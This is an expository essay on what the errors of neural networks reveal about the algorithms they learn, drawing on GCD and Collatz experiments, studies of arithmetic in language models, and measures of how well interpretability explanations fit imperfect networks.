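ARC's researchers used the weights of a ten-parameter network to work out where it would go wrong. Researchers can also reason in reverse, from a network's wrong answers to the procedure that produced them.

All algorithms that solve a task give the same answers, so a network's correct answers fit every one of them. Wrong answers are more informative, because an input has one correct answer but may have hundreds of wrong ones. Suppose a network chooses among 100 answers and gives a wrong answer that one explanation had predicted. A rival explanation is that the network runs a correct algorithm but sometimes makes a random error, with all 99 wrong answers equally likely. The error favours the first explanation by 99 to 1, and a second, independent error that this explanation also predicted raises the ratio to 9,801 to 1. A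 correct answer that both explanations predicted gives little reason to prefer either.

The first explanation deserves this credit only if researchers settled on it before looking at the errors. Once they have seen the errors, they can always add them as exceptions. The modulo-5 algorithm that returns 3 for 2 + 4 matches the network's one mistake, but it would not have helped anyone predict that mistake.

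Whether a network's errors follow a clear pattern is an unreliable guide to the procedure it runs. A pattern suggests that the procedure differs from the one the task calls for, and scattered errors suggest a correct procedure with some noise or a small margin. But GPT-5's accuracy peaks at every third number length because of its tokenizer, so that pattern may reveal little about how the model adds. The errors of ARC's ten-parameter network also follow a pattern, yet its procedure is correct except for two slightly unequal weights.

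Errors that look scattered can be just as misleading, because they may follow a rule that nobody has found. The Neural GPU's failures on single digits padded with zeros had no obvious pattern, but a trained network computes its top answer from fixed weights, without any randomness.

### The greatest common divisor

The clearest case of patterned errors comes from networks trained to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers on this task with numbers up to one million. The networks read the numbers as strings of digits, and he varied the base.

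In base 10, the trained network was right when the GCD was one of these 13 numbers, and wrong for every other GCD up to 100:

1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80, 100.

Charton's network gave the correct greatest common divisor (GCD) of a pair only when the GCD was on a list of numbers that are all products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10. For any other pair, the network answered with the largest number on the list that divides both. Charton found that networks gave the same answer to about 99.9% of pairs with the same GCD, so his rule predicts both which pairs a network will get wrong and what it will answer.

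We can work through 300,015 and 450,030 by hand. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger:

450,030 − 300,015 = 150,015

300,015 − 150,015 = 150,000

150,015 − 150,000 = 15

Since 15 also divides 150,000, the GCD is 15. The learned rule uses only the last digits. One number ends in 5 and the other in 0, so 5 divides both. The first number is odd, which rules out every even entry on the list, and it doesn't end in 25 or 75, which rules out 25. The largest entry left is 5, which is the network's answer. If the network had run Euclid's algorithm and made an error in one of the subtractions, there would be no particular reason for the answer to be 5.

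A test on random pairs would rarely include such a case. The probability that two random numbers have the GCD k is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for k = 1 and 15% for k = 2, but only 0.27% for k = 15. The probabilities of the 13 GCDs that the network gets right add up to about 84%, and Charton measured an accuracy of 84.7%. He also used a test set in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. On that set, a network that gets 13 of the 100 GCDs right has an accuracy of only about 13%.

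The gap is even easier to miss in larger bases. The network for base 420 reached 96.8% accuracy on random pairs while predicting only 38 GCDs correctly. Charton improved the results by training on more small numbers, and a network for base 2401 then reached 99.1% accuracy with 73 correct GCDs. That network still output 1 whenever the GCD was a prime between 29 and 97.

The rule also predicts that the errors will change with the base, since the last digits of a number then reveal different factors. In base 2, for example, the number of zeros at the end shows how often 2 divides a number, but nothing about 5. The networks' answers match this:

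| True GCD | Answer in base 2 | Answer in base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 |
| 32 | 32 | 16 |

Charton adds that in practice networks learn only factors that can be recognised from the last two digits. This fits base 210, where the network learned to recognise multiples of 4 but not of 8, and base 420, where it learned multiples of 16 but not of 32. But the claim can't be true in general, because the base-10 network could recognise multiples of 16, which takes the last four digits.

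With large bases and long training, networks also learned small primes that do not divide the base. A network in base 1000 made no visible progress for about 100 epochs of 300,000 training examples each. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 then jumped from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs. It later learned the products of 3 and the numbers already on its list, and its remaining errors still followed the rule about the largest listed divisor.

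### Two rules with the same errors

Even so, a second description fits the base-10 network's errors equally well. Pairs that have neither 2 nor 5 as a common factor can have a GCD of 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on. The network may output 1 for these pairs because 1 is the largest common divisor it can find. Or it may detect only that a pair belongs to this group, and output 1 because that is the group's most common GCD. The smallest GCD is also the most common in every other group, so the two descriptions predict the same output on every input, including those the network gets wrong.

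The two descriptions make different predictions when training makes all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common, as it did in another of Charton's experiments. The first predicts that the network will still answer 1 for the whole group, while the second gives no reason to expect 1 in particular. The base-10 networks sorted the pairs into the same groups as before, but their answer for a group kept changing. After one epoch, a network answered 1 for the first group and scored 81% on random pairs. An epoch later, its answers were split between 11 and 19, and its score was 6%. After the next epoch, it answered 73 and scored 4%.

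This is only indirect support for the second description, because these networks were trained on different data from the ones Charton first studied. Errors alone may also not be enough to identify an algorithm. Here they ruled out Euclid's algorithm but did not distinguish between two simpler procedures until Charton changed the training data.

The same experiment in base 1000 produced errors that look like noise. At one point, the network gave 18 different answers to pairs in the first group, none of them more than 13% of the time. Charton concluded that the network's predictions were no longer explainable. Yet by then the network got 41 GCDs right, and its answers became more varied as it divided the pairs into more groups. The answers seem to vary because the network has no basis for choosing one member of a group over another, rather than because its arithmetic is faulty.

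### Wrong loop lengths in Collatz sequences

Charton's method also works on a harder task, in which the answer can take millions of different values. The Collatz rule replaces a whole number n with n/2 if n is even and with (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd. A famous conjecture holds that repeating the rule eventually leads from any positive number to 1. As Charton and Narayanan describe in *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), they trained networks to make a whole series of steps at once. Starting from an odd number, one applies the rule for odd numbers until the result is even, then halves it until it is odd again. For example,

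53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5

has one upward step and four halvings, so the correct answer for 53 is 5. With k upward steps and k′ halvings, the answer is

κ(n) = ((3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^(k′).

k is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary. Charton and Narayanan proved that the final binary digits also determine k′, in a less obvious way. A random odd number has a given combination of k and k′ with probability 1/2^(k+k′), so long loops are rare.

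Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each, with numbers up to 10¹². Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, and many networks had accuracies close to one of a few values, such as 55%, 71% or 81%. To find out why, they grouped the inputs by their final binary digits. When they used enough digits, a network was either almost always right or almost always wrong on each group. Each group corresponds to one combination of k and k′. The base-11 network, for instance, had learned the combinations (1, 1) and (2, 1), which make up 1/4 + 1/8 of all inputs, or 37.5%, and its measured accuracy was 37.3%.

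The base-27 network gave an even answer to a quarter of the test inputs, although the correct answer is always odd. If it had guessed on the inputs it got wrong, only about half of its wrong answers would have been even, but 88% were. Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the correct one and found that the result was exactly 2, 4 or 8 in most cases, because the network had stopped halving too early.

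For inputs with one upward step, the base-27 network had learned to halve up to three times. If an input needs more, the network still halves only three times, so for 53 this rule gives 10. Similar limits apply to inputs with two, three or four upward steps. On inputs beyond these limits, 99% of the network's answers were too large by a factor that is a power of two.

The same mistake looks different in even bases, where odd numbers always end in an odd digit. The networks had learned to end every answer in an odd digit, so when they halved too few times, they gave an odd number close to the even number that this mistake would otherwise produce. In base 26, such near misses, including some in which the last digit was also missing, made up 81% of all errors. Someone looking only for exact multiples of the right answer would have found 328 of the 10,675 errors and might have dismissed the rest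 as noise.

The networks also learn to handle only a limited number of upward steps. The base-26 network was wrong on all 1,545 test inputs that needed more than six upward steps. In most of these cases, it answered as if there were six upward steps and one halving. Across the networks, Charton and Narayanan's rules account for more than 99% of answers when the number of upward steps is within the learned range, and for 85 to 95% when it is not.

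### What the Collatz errors leave open

The explanation fits the most accurate networks least well. In base 32, the network made 265 errors on 100,000 inputs, 212 of them on inputs with more than nine upward steps, so the explanation still predicts where most errors occur. But 93% of the wrong answers were within 1% of the correct one. One upward step or one halving too few would change the result by a factor of about 1.5 or 2, so these answers need an explanation other than a miscounted loop. In a typical error from the base-24 network, only the two middle digits were wrong, while the first five and last three were correct. Charton and Narayanan reasonably take these near misses as a sign that the networks do better than their accuracy suggests.

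The networks may make these errors because they saw few examples with long loops. Charton and Narayanan tested this by training new networks on data in which every k from 1 to 16 was equally common. The base-24 network improved from 99.7% to 100%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. But accuracy fell to about 1% or less in odd bases, and many even-base networks also got worse. The rarity of long loops may explain the last few errors in the best bases, but it isn't the main obstacle in the others.

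Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks perform the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths, but the errors do not show that the networks have any loops. Once k and k′ are fixed, the calculation reduces to a simple formula, such as (3n + 1)/4 for k = k′ = 1. A network could store one formula for each combination it has learned and choose among them by the ending of the input, without repeating or counting anything. For an unfamiliar input, it would use the closest formula it has. This procedure gives the same answers, right or wrong, as a loop that stops too early. Their summary, that a network learns a collection of functions one at a time, fits either procedure.

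They also don't know how networks in odd bases recognise binary endings, which depend on all the digits of the input. One way would be to convert the input to binary first. But when they trained 108 networks only to convert numbers from one base to another, just eight reached 98%, and all eight converted between closely related bases, such as 4 and 2. In both studies, the errors give a good description of the function the network computes. They narrow down the algorithms that could compute it, but finding the actual one would require looking inside the network.

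### A bag of heuristics

Studies of arithmetic in language models have mostly examined the models' internals, and have often left errors out of the analysis. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, with most of the analysis on Llama 3 8B. The prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", using the four basic operations and numbers up to 300. Each number was a single token, so the models could not process it digit by digit.

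Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, in the middle and late layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active in subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to numbers that have a certain last digit or leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule, which they call a heuristic.

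No single heuristic determines the answer. If one neuron supports all numbers from 150 to 180 and another supports all numbers ending in 8, three candidates remain, 158, 168 and 178, and a third heuristic has to favour the correct answer, 158. To test whether the model depends on such combinations, the researchers switched off the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On problems to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several relevant heuristics at once reduced accuracy much more.

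This is good evidence that the neurons help produce correct answers. But the researchers searched for the circuit using only problems the model had solved, to reduce noise. They also measured the circuit's faithfulness by the score it gives the correct answer, relative to the highest score. The circuit averaged 0.96 on this measure, which does not show whether it would make the same mistakes as the model.

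Nikankin and colleagues examined failures in a separate test, with 50 problems that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong. They first checked whether the failed problems had too few relevant heuristics, and found that they had more on average than the solved ones. They then added up how much the heuristic neurons raised the correct answer's score. The total was slightly higher for the solved problems, and they conclude that the model fails mainly because support for the correct answer is weak.

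A slight difference between two averages is not enough to predict which problems the model will get wrong. It also ignores the support for competing answers, and an answer with weak support still wins if every other answer has less. One could use the heuristics account to predict the specific wrong answer. Each neuron raises the scores of certain numbers, so one could add up these contributions for every candidate and check whether the model's actual wrong answer has the highest total. If it did, especially on problems not used to identify the heuristics, the account would explain failures as well as successes.

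### Addition on a helix

The rival account builds on the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a model's activations place each number on a line, which tracks its size, and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, like the thread of a screw, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix.

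"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes four steps by which the model GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b. The model represents a and b on separate helices, and attention heads copy both representations to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn this into scores for the possible answers.

To test the first step, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the number *a* in a prompt and replaced the new number's activations with the original number's position on the fitted helix. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they restored the full activations and 6.13 when they used a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock for the third step, but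 they could not isolate the calculation.

These interventions also used only sums that the model had answered correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the models on all 10,000 possible sums. GPT-J got about 1,950 wrong, Pythia-6.9B about 2,280 and Llama 3.1 8B about 200, and all three did worse on larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also present the Clock as a source of insight into errors, which they discuss in an appendix, but their main evidence for the helix comes from sums the models answered correctly.

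We can roughly estimate which errors the account implies. Suppose the model scores each candidate by adding four cosines, one for each circle, with equal weights. The correct answer scores 4. A candidate off by 1 scores only about 1.1, because it is on the opposite side of the smallest circle. A candidate off by 10 matches the correct answer on three circles and scores about 3.8. A candidate off by 100 matches on all four and also scores 4, so only the line separates it from the correct answer. The most likely mistakes therefore have the correct last digit. The real weights aren't equal, and GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, which could help it avoid errors of exactly 100.

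We would expect many of the same mistakes under the heuristics account. If the rule that singles out 158 is too weak, the model may answer 168 or 178, which also have the correct last digit. Such errors would suggest that wrong answers aren't random, but they wouldn't show which of the two accounts is right.

### How far the two accounts conflict

The two research teams disagree openly. Nikankin and colleagues say that language models use no robust algorithm for arithmetic, and that repeating features like the circles are only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark present the Clock as the algorithm that the models use for addition. But the two studies covered different ranges of numbers and gave the models different prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions to theirs, because the models did much better with them. The difference in accuracy is large:

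| Model | Addition up to 99 + 99 (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Addition up to 300 + 300 (Nikankin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 8B | 98.0% (version 3.1) | 97% (version 3) |

GPT-J solved about four fifths of the addition problems in one study and less than a quarter in the other, so explaining only its correct answers in the second study leaves most of its behaviour unexplained. Only the Llama models solved nearly all the problems in both studies, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for a + b had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. They suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

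The studies also describe some of the same features in different words. If a neuron responds to numbers with a certain last digit, its response repeats every ten numbers, as does a position on the circle with ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves with the same periods as the circles. When they replaced the real inputs with these fits, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. The individual neurons may therefore fit both descriptions. The studies differ on whether the neurons together build a representation of a + b that later layers use, or whether each neuron separately favours certain answers.

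The evidence for the helix is weaker beyond addition. The helix did worse than the statistical summary in three of five other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics for all four operations, though each operation used a partly different set of neurons. Both teams expect other mechanisms in models that read numbers one digit at a time. In much larger models, Bie and colleagues found mostly shifted columns and mishandled carries. We would expect these errors from a procedure that works through long numbers in pieces, which neither account describes.

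Imperfect accuracy alone does not favour heuristics over a genuine algorithm, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' imperfect accuracy with the robustness of such an algorithm. A model that ran the Clock algorithm with small margins would also make mistakes.

Checking whether errors depend only on the sum would be more informative. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the late layers of GPT-J work mainly from a + b. If mistakes arise there, the model should usually fail on 40 + 37 whenever it fails on 50 + 27, and give the same wrong answer, since both add up to 77. Heuristics that respond to the individual numbers could easily fail on only one of the two. The Clock explanation might still be right even if errors depended on the individual numbers, because the mistakes could arise earlier, when the model combines the two helices. But if problems with the same total failed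 together, it would be hard to argue that the model uses a collection of independent rules about the individual numbers.

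## What can be claimed about a network that is only mostly correct?

GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and many other networks whose algorithms researchers have described also make errors. A correct algorithm can't be an exact abstraction of such a network. Researchers can respond by denying that the network implements the algorithm, restricting that claim to inputs the network gets right, calling the algorithm an approximation with a stated error, assigning different algorithms to different inputs, or treating the algorithm as an ideal and the errors as malfunctions.

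### Denying that the network implements the algorithm

On the strict view, a network that gets one sum out of 12,769 wrong runs some procedure other than the Clock, and that procedure produces the wrong answer as well as the right ones. Researchers who take this view have a reason to look for the function that the network does compute. For example, Charton's network returns the largest common divisor that appears on a short list, and this rule describes the network far better than "Euclid's algorithm with errors" would.

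But the strict view puts a network with one error in the same class as an untrained network. By the same standard, a laptop stops implementing its software when a stray particle flips one bit in its memory. The exact procedure may also explain very little. If a model gets 100,000 of the ten billion five-digit sums wrong in no recognisable pattern, its exact procedure is addition plus a list of 100,000 exceptions.

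A defender can reply that "implements" should stay strict, and that similarity to an algorithm is a separate matter of degree. That seems right to me as a use of the word, but someone still has to say how similar the network is to the algorithm, and on which inputs.

### Keeping only the inputs that the network gets right

Many researchers analyse only prompts that the model answered correctly. Nikankin and colleagues did this when searching for their arithmetic circuit, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark when testing the helix. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how often simplified versions of a code-completion model made the same prediction as the original, counting only characters that the original had predicted correctly. The motive is sensible, because a prompt on which a model failed to add may reveal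 little about how it adds when it succeeds.

However, filtering can raise the reported IIA, the share of swaps after which the network answers as the algorithm predicts. This happens if swaps succeed less often when the network gets the base or the source wrong. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two networks, for the case where the researcher draws base and source independently.

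| Pairs of base and source (invented numbers) | IIA in this group | Share of pairs, network with 80% accuracy | Share of pairs, network with 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network gets both right | 95% | 64% | 25% |
| Network gets one right | 60% | 32% | 50% |
| Network gets neither right | 30% | 4% | 25% |
| **IIA on all pairs** | | **81%** | **61%** |
| **IIA after filtering** | | **95%** | **95%** |

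After filtering, both networks have an IIA of 95%, although the algorithm fits one of them much better. The filter discards 36% of the pairs for the more accurate network and 75% for the other, so a reader needs to know the share discarded to interpret the score.

A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the network used the algorithm. Suppose a network runs the algorithm on 60% of inputs and guesses between two names on the rest. It will be right on 80% of inputs, and a quarter of its right answers will be lucky guesses, which the filter keeps.

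The restriction is also circular unless the researcher can describe the domain without running the network. For the Neural GPU, "sums in which no carry runs through more than six columns" would be such a description, and it gives a prediction about untried sums. Early work on causal abstraction instead searched for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) consider that approach too rigid because it counts a single failed swap as a total failure.

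Even a well-defined restriction on the inputs may not keep the network's errors out of the experiments. The modulo-5 network, for example, makes only one mistake, which is to answer 3 for 2 + 4. Suppose we test it against an algorithm with a variable that stores the second number, and exclude 2 + 4 as a base and as a source. If we copy the second number from 0 + 4 into a run on 2 + 1, the algorithm adds 2 and 4 and returns 1. If the network also stores the second number separately, it will return 3, its usual answer for 2 + 4. Of the 576 swaps among the other 24 pairs, 16 recreate the excluded sum, so the IIA is 97.2% even if the hypothesis about the second number is true and every other swap succeeds.

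### Stating the error of an approximation

Researchers can also include the errors and report how often the algorithm and the network disagree. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or could be completely misleading. The score alone is not enough to tell. On a yes-or-no task, a network that followed the algorithm in only 40% of swaps and answered at random in the rest would reach 70%, because half of its random answers would match the algorithm's.

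Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a more detailed set of measures. They divide the network into steps, divide the explanation into the same number of steps, and compare the two at each one. The comparison needs a function α that translates activations into the explanation's states, and a function γ that translates those states back into activations. For each step i, they state four conditions, which they call axioms:

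- **Prefix equivalence:** if the explanation runs from the input through step i, its state equals the network's state after step i, as translated by α.
- **Component equivalence:** if the explanation's step i starts from the network's own translated state, it produces the network's next translated state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the explanation replaces the first i steps of the network, and γ turns the result into activations, the network's final answer stays the same.
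- **Component replaceability:** the final answer also stays the same if the explanation replaces only step i.

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for an input drawn from a stated distribution. The conditions do not refer to the correct answers, so unlabeled data are enough to test them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that they had trained on 2-SAT. The network has to decide whether any assignment of truth values to the variables makes a logical formula true. Each formula joins ten clauses with "and". Each clause joins two terms with "or", and a term is one of five variables or its negation. For example, the shorter formula (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is true if x₀ is true and the other variables are false. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

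According to their explanation, the network first parses the formula into clauses. It then tries out truth values for the five variables. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments make true. Finally, the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

For the parsing step, Palumbo and colleagues report an ε of 0.0000374. They found no mismatches, and the figure is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, matching what the rule of three gives for 80,000 formulas. It depends on counting "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause, which is reasonable because the order makes no logical difference. If the order counts, ε rises to 0.849.

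They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists the assignments each neuron responds to. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that keep a neuron inactive. Under prefix equivalence, the trees had an ε of 0.182 for the pattern of active neurons, and the lists had an ε of 0.309. But the lists did better on final answers, with an ε of 0.0029 against 0.0128 for the trees. Since the trees match the network's neuron activity better but its answers worse, no single error figure ranks the two descriptions.

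The lists for the 34 neurons together cover all 32 assignments, so this version of the explanation solves 2-SAT exactly and disagrees with the network on precisely the formulas the network gets wrong. The network's error rate on the test data was 0.24%, close to the reported 0.29%, which is again an upper limit. An explanation can therefore have a low ε for final answers without accounting for the network's errors. Any other correct procedure for 2-SAT would have the same ε for final answers, so the case for this one depends on the tests of its intermediate steps.

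Those tests have a weakness too. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations, they set active neurons to 2, although the threshold for calling a neuron active was 0.5. Without this amplification, replacing the activations changed about 13% of the answers with the lists and 25% with the trees. The explanation describes each neuron as either on or off, but the network's answers seem to depend on the combined strength of several moderately active neurons.

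Checking each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If every step has an error of at most ε₀, the error after i steps can be as large as i · ε₀, so this guarantee becomes worthless after 1/ε₀ steps. To show this, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses in the explanation's first step with random ones, which affected almost 10% of the formulas. The result of the last step's component test did not change, since that test starts from the network's own states, but the ε for the whole explanation rose from 0.0128 to 0.0315.

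### Why one explanation has an error of 0.000335 and of 1

Palumbo and colleagues also tested the Clock explanation on Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The explanation's middle step produces ten numbers, the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b) for each of the five frequencies. A trained network only approximates these numbers, so if α has to recover them exactly, every input counts as a mismatch and ε is 1.

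ε was still 1 after rounding to one decimal place. A state counts as a match only if all ten rounded numbers agree, and two close values can round differently. For example, 0.84 rounds to 0.8 and 0.86 rounds to 0.9.

Palumbo and colleagues then counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on the later steps of both the explanation and the network. With this definition they found no mismatches, and ε fell to 0.000335. This value again comes from the rule of three, applied to the roughly 8,940 pairs held out of training, so it reflects only the size of the test set.

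A critic could say that researchers can make ε as small as they like by loosening the definition of equality. If values count as equal when they have the same later effects, inaccuracies in the cosines and sines don't matter unless they change the answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and conclude from the result with rounding that the network doesn't represent the explanation's values exactly.

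The two replaceability axioms partly avoid this problem. They compare only final answers, so the choice of rounding does not affect them. They are still a substantive test of the explanation, because the network must give the same answer when given activations computed from the explanation's cosines and sines. But an ε for intermediate states has no meaning until the researcher specifies which states count as equal.

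### Average and worst-case agreement

Both IIA and ε are averages over a set of inputs, so an explanation with an ε of 0.003 could be wrong about every member of a class that makes up 0.3% of the inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such classes in three published circuits. Two are from GPT-2 small: one performs indirect object identification, and the other continues phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1794 to 17" with a number above 94. The third is from a small four-layer model and names the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

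For each task, they ran the circuit on every pairing of 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs, using the replacement input's activations for everything outside the circuit. They then measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Highest value found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
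| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of 0.6%, and 14.64 would mean about one in 2.3 million. The worst cases for indirect object identification often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when a sentence mentions something romantic. The dataset had only eight possible objects, so the circuit might do badly on other objects too.

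The means are also high, far above the 0.44 reported earlier for the circuit for indirect object identification. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of replacements. In the original dataset, the input and its replacement differed only in the names, while here they could also differ in the place and the object. The new test is fair even if it introduces misleading information about kisses and necklaces, because if the rest of the model plays no role in the task, its activations shouldn't matter, wherever they come from. A researcher who accepts only closely matched replacements is making a narrower claim and should say so.

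High divergence doesn't necessarily mean a different answer. In the ten worst cases for the greater-than circuit, the circuit and the full model still agreed on the most probable answer. The divergence was high because only a few continuations are possible when the year ends in 94, while a replacement ending in 01 allows almost all of them.

Random sampling can bound the divergence in all but the rarest cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that 1,282 independent samples are enough to bound the 95th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence, using the sample's 96th percentile as the bound. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples. No number of random samples bounds the maximum. Their own million combinations also give less information than a million independent samples would, because each input appears in 1,000 of them.

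These limits hold only for the distribution that supplied the samples. Friedman and colleagues tested what happens outside it by training two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences such as "[ { } ]", with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the layer that finds the matching bracket by reducing the vectors that determine its attention to a few dimensions. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the original network.

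Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the layer give all its attention to the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original everywhere except on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. As an explanation, the simplified version was closer to the correct algorithm than the network was, and it would have hidden some of the network's failures.

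Simplified versions of models trained on Java code matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model on such words to 75% in Java, and to as little as 61% in the other languages. An error estimate from one set of inputs may therefore be far too low for another, particularly when the task requires a precise procedure.

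### Different algorithms for different inputs

If an algorithm fits a network's behavior on only some inputs, another may fit it on the rest. Pîslar and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error on all 1,000 possible inputs. Any mismatch with a correct algorithm therefore had to come from the intermediate steps.

Pîslar and colleagues compared algorithms that add the three numbers, X, Y and Z, in different orders. For example, one computes X + Y and then adds Z. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had the complete sum. Between those layers, the only algorithm that fitted perfectly was what they call the trivial model, which has a single variable containing the final answer and so does not show how the network computes it.

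They solve this by dividing the inputs among several algorithms. For every pair of inputs, they record whether swaps in the two directions give the result an algorithm predicts. A search program then finds a large group of inputs on which one algorithm reaches a chosen IIA, removes that group, and repeats the search on the rest. Inputs that fit no informative algorithm go to the trivial model. The strength of the resulting hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to informative algorithms.

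There is a trade-off between IIA and strength. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% and a strength of zero, while assigning every input to one informative algorithm gives a strength of 100% but may give a low IIA. On a second task, with 64 logical formulas, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues required an IIA of only 80%, single algorithms and combinations both covered all inputs, so the combinations no longer had an advantage.

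The program may overfit because it chooses the groups by looking at which swaps succeed. With enough algorithms and small enough groups, some combination of them will fit almost any network. The required IIA also applies only to swaps within a group. If two groups each contain half of the inputs, about half of all swaps combine a base from one group with a source from the other, and the reported IIA doesn't cover them.

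Pîslar and colleagues limit the danger by using only a few simple algorithms and keeping the alignment they had learned separately for each one. A rule that determines an input's group in advance would be a stronger safeguard. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary network that adds in a different order depending on the size of X. The Collatz networks come close to a real example, because the last binary digits of an input predicted which loop lengths the network would use.

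A rule of this kind could also cover errors. It would separate the inputs on which the network follows a correct algorithm from those on which it follows a specific wrong algorithm. The combined algorithm could then agree with the network on every input, and researchers could test it on new inputs.

### Competence and performance

The remaining option is to claim that the network uses the correct algorithm on every input and that its errors are failures to carry it out. This idea is familiar in linguistics from Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. People who know their language still lose track of long sentences, and Chomskyan linguists attribute this to limited memory or attention, not to gaps in the speaker's grammar.

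Millière and Buckner point out that the distinction applies to language models in both directions. A model may do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, or it may have the ability and still make errors. They also describe a common complaint that the distinction lets anyone protect a favourite theory by blaming its failures on performance, and that researchers rarely provide independent evidence for the limits they invoke, even for humans.

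Such evidence is easier to get for neural networks. A researcher can identify the limit, remove it, and check whether the errors disappear while everything else stays the same. ARC's ten-parameter network is a good candidate for this test, since its errors come from two slightly unequal weights. Charton's base-10 network would fail it because its errors follow from a different rule, so there is no slip to correct.

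Not every improvement is evidence of competence, though. GPT-5 became far better at multiplication when it could reason at length before answering. The network may already have had the right algorithm and lacked the space to run it, or the written steps may have let the system use an algorithm that the network can't run on its own.

### Plus and quus

To call an output an error, we need to know what the network was supposed to compute. Saul Kripke's 1982 commentary on Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar problem about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates his argument with a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise returns 5. All her past answers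 fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 right and 5 wrong.

One answer is that she is disposed to give the sum. Kripke objects that she has no such disposition for numbers too large for her to add, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. He also objects that dispositions describe what she would say, not what she should say. If she regularly forgets a carry, she is disposed to give a wrong answer.

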